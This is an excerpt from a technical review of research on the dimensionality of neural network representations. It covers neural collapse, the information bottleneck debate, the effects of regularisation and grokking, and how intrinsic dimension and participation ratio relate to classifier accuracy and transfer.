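| Within-class variance relative to variance between class means | Whole-dataset participation ratio | Within-class participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57 | 50 |
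| 1 | 31 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 |

Uniformly shrinking the variation within a class doesn't change the class's participation ratio or TwoNN estimate, so a network can come very close to neural collapse without its within-class dimension falling. The participation ratio of the whole dataset does fall, but towards a value that depends only on the number of classes.

Many networks stop well short of full collapse. Full collapse would give a participation ratio of 99 for CIFAR-100 and 9 for CIFAR-10, but Farrell found no significant difference between the two datasets in VGG-11. Li and colleagues also conclude that measurements of trained networks and of high-level visual cortex do not support full collapse. Collapse on the training images does not necessarily carry over to new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022)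 confirms the original finding on training data but reports a "failure of test collapse" for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Papyan, Han and Donoho proposed that collapse improves generalisation and robustness, but collapse confined to the training set is weak evidence for that, and collapse can make new classes harder to learn.

### Compression from layer to layer

Neural collapse describes the last hidden layer. In *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) worked out how much each earlier layer contributes in a deep linear network, which has no activation functions. A single matrix could compute the same function as such a network, but training still spreads the computation across its layers.

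Their theorem assumes that the training images are nearly perpendicular vectors of length about 1, which requires at least as many input values as images. It also assumes that the trained weights fit the labels with the smallest possible overall matrix and that the layers share the work equally. With $n$ images per class, the network must then amplify the direction of each class mean by $\sqrt n$ in total, so each of $L$ layers amplifies it by $n^{1/(2L)}$. Each layer multiplies nearly all other directions by a small factor $\varepsilon$. The ratio of within-class to between-class variance therefore changes at every layer by a factor of about

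$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{n^{1/L}}$$

With ten classes, 100 images per class, six layers and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, each layer of the model cuts the ratio of within-class to between-class variance about 24-fold. The participation ratio of the training set falls from 999 at the input to about 236 after the first layer, 13 after the second and 9.1 after the third. Within each class it stays at 99, because each layer shrinks every within-class direction by the same factor.

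Real datasets such as CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images with 3,072 input values each, violate the assumption about the inputs. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained two eight-layer networks on CIFAR-10, one with only ReLU layers and one with three ReLU layers followed by five linear layers. In both, a linear probe fitted the training labels almost perfectly from an early layer on, and the numerical rank of the representation fell through the later layers. The linear layers behaved much like the ReLU layers they replaced.

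Adding linear layers to a small ReLU network also raised its test accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Extra linear layers do not let a network compute anything new, so the gain must come from the solution that training finds. The experiment does not show that compression is the reason, since depth also changes the speed and path of training.

### The low-rank bias of depth and weight decay

Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, pushes deep networks to use few directions. Suppose $L$ weight matrices in a row must together amplify a direction by a factor $s$. The penalty is smallest when each matrix contributes $s^{1/L}$, which adds $L s^{2/L}$ to the sum of squared weights. When $L$ is large, $s^{2/L}$ is close to 1 for any nonzero $s$, so the penalty depends mostly on how many directions the network keeps.

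The table compares scaling ten directions by 1 with scaling two directions by $\sqrt5$, which gives the same total variance.

| Matrices in a row | Squared weights for ten directions | Squared weights for two directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 50 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 23.5 |

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, showed that low-rank bias can make neural collapse suboptimal. They treated the activations that enter the last $L$ layers as free variables and minimised the squared error plus weight decay. With at least four layers and six classes, or three layers and ten classes, they constructed a solution with a lower loss than one whose class means are equally spaced in every layer.

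For ten classes, the construction assigns each class a different pair out of five directions, and the class mean has equal components along both. Before the last ReLU, each unit has negative weights on two directions and positive weights on the other three. Its activation is negative for the class assigned those two directions, zero for classes that share one of them, and positive for the three classes that share neither. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and the ten resulting patterns are linearly independent, so the readout can still identify every class. The participation ratio of the ten class means is 4 before the ReLU and 6.4 after it, compared with 9 under full collapse. In general, the construction needs only about $\sqrt{2C}$ directions for $C$ classes.

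All images of a class still map to the same point in the lowest-loss solution, so the low-rank bias conflicts only with the equal spacing of the class means. Súkeník and colleagues also found very low-rank solutions when they trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Strong weight decay, a high learning rate and narrow layers made these solutions more likely. With weak weight decay, a low learning rate or wide layers, training often ended in neural collapse, even where a lower-rank solution would have had a lower loss.

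Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, extended the result to the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers use. They argue that neural collapse still appears so often because it is more common than other solutions in the loss landscape. Architecture may matter as well. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) cites a later paper, co-written by Mondelli, whose title states that neural collapse is globally optimal in deep regularised ResNets and transformers. Both architectures have skip connections that carry activations past each layer unchanged, so a plausible explanation is that keeping a direction requires no extra weight in each layer.

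The loss in these proofs contains only the training error and the penalty, so the low-rank bias acts regardless of how well the network performs on new data. A low dimension in a deep, strongly regularised network therefore does not by itself indicate that the network has found a simple rule.

### The information bottleneck debate

In the best-known claim that compression during training causes generalisation, compression means a reduction in the mutual information between the input and a layer's activations. According to the information bottleneck theory, a good layer keeps the information that predicts the label and discards the rest.

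In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tested this on networks with up to seven hidden layers, ranging from 12 to 2 tanh units wide. The networks classified 4,096 equally likely input patterns into two classes. To measure how much information each layer held about the input, they divided each unit's range into 30 bins and counted which inputs landed in the same combination of bins. A layer that gives every input its own combination holds 12 bits, and one that merges the inputs in pairs holds 11.

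Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw a short fitting phase, in which layers gained information about the label, followed by a much longer compression phase, in which layers lost information about the input. They attributed the compression to the noise of stochastic gradient descent, and believed that this compression largely explained the absence of overfitting in deep networks.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment and found the same two phases with tanh units, but with ReLU units information about the input only rose. They explained the difference with a single unit that receives a Gaussian input through one weight. As the weight grows during training, nearly all of a tanh unit's activations move close to −1 or 1, so they fall into two bins and carry about one bit of information. A ReLU unit sends half of the inputs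 to zero, but the activations for the other half spread over more and more bins.

Three further results count against the causal claim:

- Training on the full dataset at every step, which removes the noise, produced about as much compression.
- Deep linear networks that learned from noisy examples generalised without any compression, and other networks compressed without generalising well.
- When some of the inputs were irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers did lose information about them, but they lost it while fitting the labels and not in a later phase.

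The measurement of mutual information was also in doubt. If a network adds no noise and receives continuous inputs, the mutual information between its inputs and its activations is generally infinite. The finite values come from binning the activations, which the network does not do. Saxe and colleagues described linear networks that compute exactly the same function, and so generalise equally well, but differ in binned information.

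The binned measure reflects how tightly the activations cluster, so it is related to dimension, but neither determines the other. A fully collapsed ten-class layer holds 3.3 bits of information and has a participation ratio of 9, whereas a layer that places every input at a different point on a line has a participation ratio of 1 and, with fine enough bins, loses no information.

Researchers still disagree about how common the compression phase is. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reviews conflicting findings, including a 2023 analysis that found both fitting and compression in VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Several of the disagreements come from the estimators, which become unreliable in wide layers. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided the problem partly by using hidden units that output only 0 or 1, which makes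 the information finite. They also analysed mostly layers of ten units or fewer, because 10,000 test images are too few for a reliable estimate in wider layers.

Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks on four datasets. Compression was common, with most networks losing at least 25% of their peak information about the input by the end of training, but its link to accuracy varied in sign. They computed rank correlations between final information and accuracy for 19 combinations of dataset, architecture and layer. Networks that kept more information were significantly more accurate in 12 combinations and significantly less accurate in four, and there was no significant relation in the other three. On MNIST, the correlation was −0.76 for one architecture and 0.78 for another.

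The results suggest that a layer can lose information by discarding either irrelevant variation or what the task needs. The networks in each group differed mainly in weight decay, and very strong weight decay makes a network underfit, so the sign of the correlation can depend on which strengths the researchers include. The hidden layers were also very small by current standards.

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) found new support for the theory in language models. In *Learning is Forgetting*, they tracked the training of OLMo2 7B, an open model with seven billion weights. Its representations first gained information about the text, then slowly lost information about the input. Smaller models did not compress the input as well. Across six families of models, those with a higher ratio of information about the output to information about the input tended to score better on six benchmarks.

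Their estimator scales each activation vector to length 1 and compares it with random points on a sphere, so it measures how widely the vectors' directions spread. The objection that the measuring procedure is not part of the network applies here too. The benchmark result is a correlation across finished models, so it does not revive the claim that the compression phase causes generalisation. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026), a more general theory of training, also describes that causal link as unproven. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) rebuilds information bottleneck theory around synergy, the information that inputs carry only in combination.

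In *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, Sakamoto and Sato (2025) propose that neural collapse explains the compression phase. They scale the activations so that the longest vector has length 1, then add a little Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. They prove that the activations then carry at most $v/(2\sigma^2)$ of information about the input that is irrelevant to the label, where $v$ is the average within-class variance, so this bound falls as the classes contract.

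### Rich and lazy training

How much training changes a representation depends heavily on the size of the starting weights. In a network with one hidden unit and output $a \cdot w \cdot x$, if both weights start at 3, raising the output for $x = 1$ from 9 to 10 takes only a 5% increase in each weight. If both start at 0.1, raising the output by the same amount, from 0.01 to 1.01, takes a tenfold increase. Large starting weights therefore lead to lazy training, which leaves the hidden layer close to its random start, and small ones lead to rich training, which reshapes it.

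Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, compared the two in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The inputs were images of a blob together with a signal for one of two contexts. The network had to respond to the blob's horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other.

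| | Rich (starting scale 0.01) | Lazy (starting scale 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Components for 95% of the variance | 6 | 9 |
| Components needed to keep full accuracy | 3 | 8 |
| Training speed | Slower | Up to ten times faster |
| Accuracy with noisy inputs | Higher | Lower |

The rich networks needed three components, as many as the task has relevant variables (the two positions and the context). In each context they shrank the variation in the irrelevant position, and they represented the positions relevant in the two contexts along perpendicular directions. The lazy networks kept the whole grid of positions in both contexts, much as the input presented it. Flesch and colleagues also scanned people who sorted pictures of trees by how leafy or how branchy they were, depending on the context. Activity in frontal and parietal areas resembled the rich solution.

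This is good evidence that rich training lowers dimension and improves resistance to noise on this task. However, the starting scale also affects much besides dimension, and generalisation was tested only with noise. The lazy networks retained information about the irrelevant position, which would have been useful if the task had changed.

Korte, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?*, varied the starting scale to test whether the effect of an architecture depends on dimension. They compared a single recurrent network with a modular one, which sent each of two tasks to its own group of recurrent units and combined the groups in a shared readout. The networks learned task A, then task B, then returned to task A. In each task, they placed six plants on a dial for summer and for winter, with a fixed angle between the two seasons. Task B used new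 plants, and its angle was the same as in task A, slightly different or very different.

With large starting weights, the representations needed many principal components to reach 99% of the variance, and the two architectures arranged them similarly. With small starting weights, the dimension fell sharply and the architectures diverged. The modular network used closely aligned directions when the two tasks shared an angle, partly aligned directions when the angles were similar, and more separate directions when they were very different. The single network showed a much weaker version of this pattern. It also showed more interference, meaning that after learning task B it answered task A with the angle from task B.

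Korte and colleagues conclude that architectural separation matters once a representation has few directions to share between tasks. Low dimension thus hurt the single network, whereas it seemed to help in Flesch's experiment. Korte and colleagues acknowledge that starting scale also changes how easily a network trains, so the experiment does not isolate dimension as the cause. They also tested only one sequence of two tasks.

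### Regularisation and sudden generalisation

Weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training, are standard ways to improve test accuracy. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022) studied how both methods affect intrinsic dimension in *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with different strengths of each method and ran TwoNN on activations for held-out images. All the networks fitted the training set perfectly.

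Stronger regularisation consistently lowered the estimated dimensionality of the last hidden layer. Accuracy on held-out images rose with regularisation up to a point, then fell quickly while the last-layer estimate kept falling. The highest estimate in any layer, which always came after the network's first block, dropped at the same time as accuracy. The most accurate networks had a high peak early and a low estimate in the last layer. Brown and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between extracting varied features early and keeping a simple representation at the end.

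Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the early peak cannot be a true rise in intrinsic dimension, but argue that the estimates still track the complexity of a representation. The relation between dimension and accuracy is also not monotonic, so low dimension would look better in a comparison of only weakly regularised networks, and high dimension would look better in a comparison of only strongly regularised ones.

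Brown and colleagues also studied grokking, or delayed generalisation. They trained 16 small transformers on modular division, varying the weight decay and the amount of training data. The estimated dimension of the last layer's representations fell suddenly when accuracy on held-out problems rose. In some runs with little data, the estimate first spiked and then settled below its earlier level. The lowest estimate averaged 8.53 in networks that generalised and 16.16 in networks that did not within 40,000 steps.

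The gap between those two averages is hard to interpret because weight decay and the amount of data differed between runs, and both affect whether a network generalises. The timing within a run is better evidence because both settings stay fixed.

Sakamoto and Sato found a similar coincidence in a four-layer network trained on MNIST from starting weights eight times the usual size. Within-class variance, measured relative to the length of the longest activation vector, fell when test accuracy rose, long after the network had fitted its training images. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier. In their theory, the delay arises because the number of steps needed to fit the training data scales with $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, while the number needed for the variance to collapse scales with $1/(\lambda\eta)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. With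 $\lambda = 0.01$, collapse can take on the order of a hundred times longer.

They also prove a bound on test error. For two classes, the chance of misclassifying an image of one class is at most $1/(1 + m^2/v)$, where $v$ is the total variance of that class and $m$ measures how far its mean lies on the correct side of the boundary. If $m^2$ is nine times $v$, the bound is 10%. The bound is the same whether the class varies along one direction or a hundred, so it supports contraction as an explanation for late generalisation but gives no evidence about the role of dimension. Uniform contraction does not change TwoNN estimates, so the fall that Brown and colleagues measured means that the shape of the cloud changed as well. Their experiments do not establish whether that change helped the transformers generalise or merely accompanied generalisation.

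## Image classifiers compared on the task they were trained for

Controlled experiments change one setting at a time, mostly in small networks. Surveys measure the dimension of trained classifiers' representations and correlate it with accuracy on new images from the same classes. They cover larger and better networks, but these differ in many ways at once. The sign of the correlation also varies between surveys. Accurate classifiers tend to have a low intrinsic dimension in their last layers but a high participation ratio.

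### Fourteen ImageNet networks

Ansuini and colleagues compared AlexNet, eight versions of VGG with 11 to 19 layers and five ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, all trained on ImageNet. In the VGG networks and ResNets, the within-class TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension peaked at 100 to 120 between 20% and 40% of the way through the network, then fell, often to about ten at the output. Plotted against relative depth, the curves for networks of very different depth nearly coincided. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in four of these networks with three estimators. Schulte and Rügamer proved that the true dimension cannot rise, so the curves describe the cloud of representations only at the scale of the distance between neighbouring images.

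Ansuini and colleagues expected an intrinsic dimension of about ten at the output, because ten yes-or-no coordinates give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, just enough for ImageNet's roughly 1,000 categories. However, this assumes that each coordinate takes only two values. A linear readout can pick out any number of classes placed around a circle, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1.

The dimensionality estimates for mixed categories in the last hidden layer ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet. They rose with top-5 error, the share of test images whose true class is not among the network's five best guesses. The correlation was 0.94 across all the networks and 0.99 among the five ResNets.

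The correlation is strong but comes from few networks, and those with lower estimates were also generally newer and deeper. Any property that changes with depth would produce a similar correlation. Ansuini and colleagues also trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 from 50 random initialisations and found no correlation between dimension and accuracy ($r = -0.003$). They point out that accuracy hardly varied between these runs, and conclude that the differences among the 14 networks come mostly from architecture.

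The sampling of categories may also explain part of the correlation. Each estimate used 1,800 images from about 1,000 categories, so about 30% of the images had exactly one other image of their class in the sample. If the classes are tight, the nearest neighbour of such an image is the other image of its class, and the second nearest comes from a different class. The ratio of the second distance to the first then grows with the gap between classes.

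Suppose the other 70% of images have the ratios expected in 20 dimensions, with an average log ratio of 0.05. If the second neighbour of each remaining image is 10% farther away than the classmate, the overall estimate falls from 20 to 15.7, and if it is 30% farther away, the estimate falls to 8.8. A better classifier probably separates its classes more cleanly, so its estimate could be lower even if the classes and the arrangement of their centres kept the same dimension. Leaving out the largest tenth of the ratios, as Facco and colleagues did, would weaken this effect but not remove it.

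### Controls with untrained networks, random labels and added brightness

The rise and fall of the TwoNN estimate with depth comes from training. In an untrained VGG-16, the estimate stayed nearly flat across the layers. Training raised it greatly in the middle layers and lowered it in the last hidden layer. In contrast, the number of principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance followed roughly the same curve in trained and untrained networks.

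Ansuini and colleagues then trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with shuffled labels. It fitted the training images perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones. The estimated dimensionality of its representations grew over the second half of the network and nearly reached ten, the maximum for its ten-unit output, whereas it fell when the network was trained on the true labels. This makes sense because a network that memorises arbitrary labels cannot merge similar images. But the control only compares a network that generalises with one that cannot, so the measure may still fail to rank networks that all generalise.

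The same small network showed no early rise in estimated dimension on ordinary MNIST. Ansuini and colleagues produced one by adding a random amount of brightness to each image, equal for all its pixels. This stretched the input cloud along one direction and lowered its estimated dimension from about 13 to about 3. The network still reached about 98% accuracy, and the estimated dimension now rose across the layers before it fell. Ansuini and colleagues suggest that early layers remove irrelevant variation of this kind, which also fits Cagnetta and colleagues' explanation that the rise comes from undoing a stretch.

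Dimensionality changed less regularly over training. When Ansuini and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with a low learning rate, the estimated dimensionality of the last hidden layer dropped at first and then slowly rose, with hardly any overfitting. Ma and colleagues proposed in 2018 that such a rise signals that a network has begun to overfit wrong labels. Ansuini and colleagues conclude that this signal is not always reliable and may depend on the architecture and the data.

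### Fifty-two networks and the participation ratio

The participation ratio of the final representation, by contrast, correlates positively with accuracy across 52 pretrained ImageNet networks. The networks come from 13 architecture families and range in accuracy from 58% to 86%. The partial correlation, controlling for model size, is 0.75.

The same comparison also included total compression, a score for how much the participation ratio changes between input and output, which is negative when the ratio falls. Total compression has a partial correlation of −0.72 with accuracy, so more accurate networks tend to reduce the participation ratio more, yet they end with a higher one. Both results can hold only if their participation ratio is also much higher near the input.

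Controlling for size does not remove differences in training recipes or in the width of the last hidden layer, which caps the participation ratio. The result covers far more architectures than the 14-network comparison, but neither can separate the effect of dimension from the effects of other improvements in image classifiers.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers trained three networks on CIFAR-10 and changed the activations of the last hidden layer without retraining. They either added random noise or kept only the largest principal components. For ResNet-18, which started at 86.8% accuracy, the results were:

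| Change to the last hidden layer | Participation ratio | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 0 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.2 | 26.6 | −0.1 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.4 | 104.5 | −1.0 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.6 | 228.8 | −1.5 |
| Keep 16 components | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Keep 9 components | 8.1 | −0.1 |
| Keep 8 components | 7.4 | −3.0 |
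| Keep 7 components | 6.5 | −5.2 |

The researchers took the noise test as evidence that a higher participation ratio causes lower accuracy. Across the three networks and all noise levels, the change in participation ratio correlated at −0.94 with the change in accuracy. Uniform noise, dropout and salt-and-pepper noise (which sets random units to extreme values) gave similar correlations in ResNet-18.

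Noise both spreads variance over more directions and obscures the information that the readout uses, but either effect can occur without the other. Adding five hundred units with random activity and no connection to the readout would raise the participation ratio without changing any prediction. If a ten-class layer has a variance of 1 in each of nine directions, and noise with a variance of 100 enters along one of them, the participation ratio falls from 9 to 1.2. Accuracy would also fall, because the readout loses most of the information in that direction.

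The sizes of the effects also suggest that the damage to the information matters more than the rise in participation ratio. Noise that raised ResNet-18's participation ratio 23-fold lowered its accuracy by only 1.5 points. The same amount of noise lowered accuracy by 75.7 points in DenseNet-121, where each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers. This one network probably accounts for much of the pooled correlation. The noise test also does not explain the survey result, because noise raised the participation ratio and lowered accuracy, whereas the surveyed networks with a higher participation ratio were more accurate.

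The projection test is more informative. Accuracy hardly changed with nine or more components and dropped sharply at eight. ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 showed the same pattern. Under neural collapse, ten equally spaced class means occupy nine directions, and the networks evidently need little else for this task. Removing the other directions did not make any of the three networks noticeably more accurate, so the test does not support the idea that a lower dimension improves a trained classifier.

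### Small language models and the number of classes

The same researchers fine-tuned eight small language models, including versions of BERT and ELECTRA, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Models with lower participation ratios tended to be more accurate (the correlation was −0.96, or −0.90 after controlling for size). The ratio was 4.4 for BERT-tiny, which reached 83.5% accuracy, and 1.3 for ELECTRA-base, which reached 95.3%. Across four models fine-tuned on a three-class task (whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither), the correlation was −0.94.

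The number of classes could explain why the sign differs from ImageNet. A fully collapsed representation has a participation ratio of 1 for two classes, 2 for three classes and 999 for 1,000 classes. The ratio cannot fall below 1, so better separation in fine-tuned two-class models lowers it towards that limit. ImageNet networks probably approach their limit from below. A layer with 512 units cannot reach 999, and the class means may vary mostly along a few broad distinctions, such as animals against objects. Separating similar breeds of dog then adds directions and raises the ratio. Nobody has shown that the number of classes accounts for the whole difference, but this explanation does not depend on a difference between vision and language.

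The researchers also measured 15 pretrained language models that generate text, and reported a correlation of 0.69 between the final participation ratio and the total-compression score, which already includes that ratio. They did not measure accuracy in this test, so it provides no evidence about performance.

### Local dimension in larger and smaller networks

Yu and colleagues studied local intrinsic dimension mainly in ConvNeXt, a family of modern convolutional networks. They list 60 ConvNeXt models, which vary widely in size and differ in pretraining data. The inputs were photographs of natural scenes that people also viewed in a brain scanner. Models with lower local intrinsic dimension, as measured by the Levina–Bickel estimate at 100 neighbours, had significantly higher ImageNet accuracy.

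The relation weakened as the neighbourhoods grew and could change sign at large sizes, and two other estimators gave a similar trend. To check whether this was only an effect of sample size, Yu and colleagues took the 1,000 nearest neighbours of one randomly chosen image and estimated the dimension within that group. The correlation with accuracy remained, but it weakened when they used 1,000 images drawn at random from the whole set.

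Yu and colleagues conclude that global measures of dimension do not capture the relation. However, their global measure is the same nearest-neighbour estimator with a larger neighbourhood, not the participation ratio. Their finding therefore does not conflict with the result for the 52 networks, which concerns linear dimension.

Yu and colleagues also compared 51 models from four families: 20 ConvNeXts, 20 ResNets, eight ResMLPs (networks without convolutions or attention) and three vision transformers. The correlation was somewhat weaker than within ConvNeXt but still significant. The average dimension did not differ systematically between families, so the correlation does not simply come from one family being both more accurate and lower-dimensional. They used a neighbourhood of 50 for this test because it had worked best in the earlier analysis, and choosing it this way tends to make the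 correlation look stronger.

Model size is a more serious problem. Log parameter count correlated at −0.756 with local dimension and 0.949 with accuracy. If size were the only link between the two, dimension and accuracy would still have a correlation of about $-0.756 \times 0.949 = -0.72$. More pretraining data also lowered local dimension and raised accuracy. Yu and colleagues interpret these results as a geometric explanation of why scaling up helps, but the data fit equally well if larger models become more accurate for other reasons and lower local dimension is a by-product.

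### Natural and medical images

The networks in these comparisons all learned natural images. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, trained three VGG networks and three ResNets on four natural datasets, including ImageNet and MNIST, and on seven radiology datasets, including brain scans and chest X-rays. Every task had two classes and between 500 and 1,750 training images, and they trained every network until it fully fitted those images. Test loss typically rose with the TwoNN estimate in the last hidden layer, more steeply for medical images.

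They derived this relation from the distance between a test image and the training set. A network that fits its training data has no loss at any training point. If the network and the true labelling are both Lipschitz, the loss at a test point is at most a constant times the distance to the nearest training point. That distance shrinks like $N^{-1/d}$ when $N$ points cover a $d$-dimensional surface, so

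$$\text{test loss} \lesssim K\, N^{-1/d}$$

With 1,750 images, increasing $d$ from 10 to 20 raises the bound by 45%. Halving the bound requires $2^d$ times as many images, or about 1,000 times as many for $d = 10$ and about a million for $d = 20$.

When $d$ is the dimension of the raw images, $K$ depends on what Konz and Mazurowski call label sharpness, which they estimate as the inverse of the smallest distance between two images with different labels. Label sharpness was about 2.5 times as high for medical datasets as for natural-image datasets, since a small tumour can change the label of an otherwise ordinary scan. Including it improved the fit of the law for all six networks. A dataset of skin photographs, which share features with both kinds of image, gave test losses between those of the two groups. They caution that other differences between the two kinds could contribute.

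The version for hidden layers is less convincing. It drops label sharpness because the output function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but this ignores the weights between the last hidden layer and that function. Without label sharpness, it predicts the same curve for natural and medical images, so it cannot explain why the measured curves differ. The networks also learned different tasks, so a harder dataset could raise both the dimension and the loss. The study is therefore better evidence about which datasets are hard to learn than about which of two networks will do better on the same dataset.

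Konz and Mazurowski also argue that the dimension of the training images is an approximate upper bound on the dimension of the last hidden layer, and their measurements mostly agree. Their proof treats two upper bounds on the loss as exact values. For true intrinsic dimension, the theorem that Lipschitz layers cannot raise this dimension implies the same result without that step.

In *Pre-processing and Compression*, a companion study of the same datasets and architectures, Konz and Mazurowski (2024) found that the estimated dimension of the representations peaked on average 57% of the way through networks trained on natural images and 35% of the way through those trained on medical images. They suggest that medical tasks need features that are less abstract. The two groups overlap, however, with the peak at 40% for ImageNet and 65% for knee X-rays. The peak dimension was roughly twice the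 estimated dimension of the training images, and the two had a correlation of 0.89.

Konz and Mazurowski found a peak dimensionality of 39 for ImageNet, whereas Ansuini and colleagues found 100 to 120 in networks from the same two families. These values are not comparable, because Konz and Mazurowski trained their networks on two classes with at most 1,750 images and estimated dimensionality using 20 neighbours and both classes together.

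### Compact within classes, spread between them

The comparisons differ in what they measure and in the images they use:

| Comparison | Measure of dimension | Images | Higher accuracy goes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansuini and colleagues, 14 networks | TwoNN, last hidden layer | About two per ImageNet category | Lower dimension |
| 52 ImageNet networks | Participation ratio, final representation | All classes pooled | Higher dimension |
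| Yu and colleagues, 60 ConvNeXts and 51 models from four families | Levina–Bickel, small neighbourhoods | Natural scenes | Lower dimension |
| Konz and Mazurowski, 6 networks on 11 datasets | TwoNN, last hidden layer | Two-class training sets | Lower dimension |

These results could both hold if a good classifier keeps each class compact and spreads the class means over many directions. Nearest-neighbour estimates depend mostly on how compact the classes are, and the participation ratio of the pooled data depends mostly on how widely the class means are spread. Suppose network A spreads its class means evenly over 50 directions and varies evenly in 20 other directions within each class, with equal total variance between and within classes. Its pooled participation ratio is 57. Network B spreads its class means evenly over 200 directions and varies evenly in ten other directions within each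 class, with a tenth as much variance within classes as between them. Its pooled participation ratio is 202. From A to B, the within-class dimension halves and the pooled dimension more than triples.

The most direct support comes from measuring both kinds of dimension in the same networks. *Dimensionality Mismatch Between Brains and Artificial Neural Networks* reports that linear dimension increases in most networks if the features are pooled, while nonlinear dimension collapses in the later layers. The two can therefore move in opposite directions, but this result compares layers, not networks of different accuracy. The projection test on CIFAR-10 is also consistent with the account, as nine directions between the classes carried nearly all the information the networks used. The change of sign that Yu and colleagues saw at large neighbourhood sizes, where an estimate reaches beyond groups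 of similar images, is consistent with it too.

There is weaker evidence that better networks represent each class in fewer dimensions. Ansuini and colleagues measured the dimension of single categories at each layer, but they correlated accuracy only with the estimate for mixed categories, which can fall just because the classes are farther apart. Yu and colleagues used natural scenes that were not sorted into ImageNet classes, so their local estimates do not measure within-class dimension either. Brown and colleagues also found that stronger regularisation kept lowering the last-layer estimate even after accuracy had begun to fall.

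A direct test would compare networks of one family and similar size, measuring the within-class dimension, the participation ratio of the class means and the ratio of within-class to between-class variance in each. The account predicts that accuracy rises with the participation ratio and falls with the variance ratio. If accuracy is unrelated to within-class dimension once the variance ratio is held fixed, then it depends on how tight the classes are rather than on how many dimensions they have.

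## Transfer to classes the network was not trained on

An accurate classifier that keeps each training class compact may discard variation that a different task needs. Researchers measure this effect by fitting linear probes to the last hidden layer's activations to distinguish classes absent from training.

### Losses that raise ImageNet accuracy

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine different loss functions. They fitted linear probes for eight other datasets, whose classes include types of car, flower and food. The standard loss, softmax cross-entropy, gave the lowest ImageNet accuracy (77.0%) but the best transfer on most datasets. A variant called cosine softmax reached 77.9% on ImageNet, but its probe accuracy on cars was 36.7%, compared with 60.3% for the standard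 loss.

The losses differed in how tightly they packed each class. Kornblith and colleagues defined the distance between two activation vectors as one minus the cosine of the angle between them, and measured class separation as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average distance within a class}}{\text{average distance overall}}$$

Class separation was 0.35 for the standard loss, 0.64 for cosine softmax and 0.85 for squared error, which transferred worst. Across the losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average probe accuracy was −0.93.

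To vary separation while keeping the same loss, they changed the temperature of cosine softmax, a constant that divides the cosines before the softmax is applied. At a temperature of 0.01, a cosine difference of 0.1 between the right class and a wrong one becomes 10, which is enough for a low loss. At 0.08 it becomes only 1.25, so the network has to push the classes further apart.

| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Probe accuracy, cars | Probe accuracy, flowers |
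|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.24 | 62.9% | 93.6% |
| 0.03 | 77.5% | 0.48 | 51.8% | 87.4% |
| 0.05 | 77.6% | 0.63 | 38.6% | 78.3% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.77 | 25.7% | 63.2% |

Between temperatures of 0.03 and 0.08, ImageNet accuracy barely changed while probe accuracy on cars halved. Beyond a certain point, more separation therefore reduced transfer without improving accuracy on the trained task.

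Separation helped when the new task reused the old classes. When Kornblith and colleagues replaced the ImageNet readout with one fitted to 40,000 held-out ImageNet images, the networks with greater separation did better. Slightly greater separation helped on only one transfer dataset, a set of 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 of which are ImageNet classes. The damage was confined to the last third of the network. When they retrained all the layers on the new task, average accuracy was between 85.1% and 86.4% for every loss.

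Class separation measures how tight the classes are, not how many directions they vary in. The probes also had a penalty on large weights, which makes low-variance directions harder to use, so these results cannot show whether the networks had lost the information about cars or only kept it in low-variance directions.

### Networks with similar accuracy and different dimension

Chou and colleagues measured the dimension directly. They trained several architectures, including ResNets, VGGs and a DenseNet, on CIFAR-10 with four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay, three random seeds and two optimisers. All the networks fitted at least 99% of the training images and scored between 88% and 95% on test images, yet their probe accuracy on new classes varied widely.

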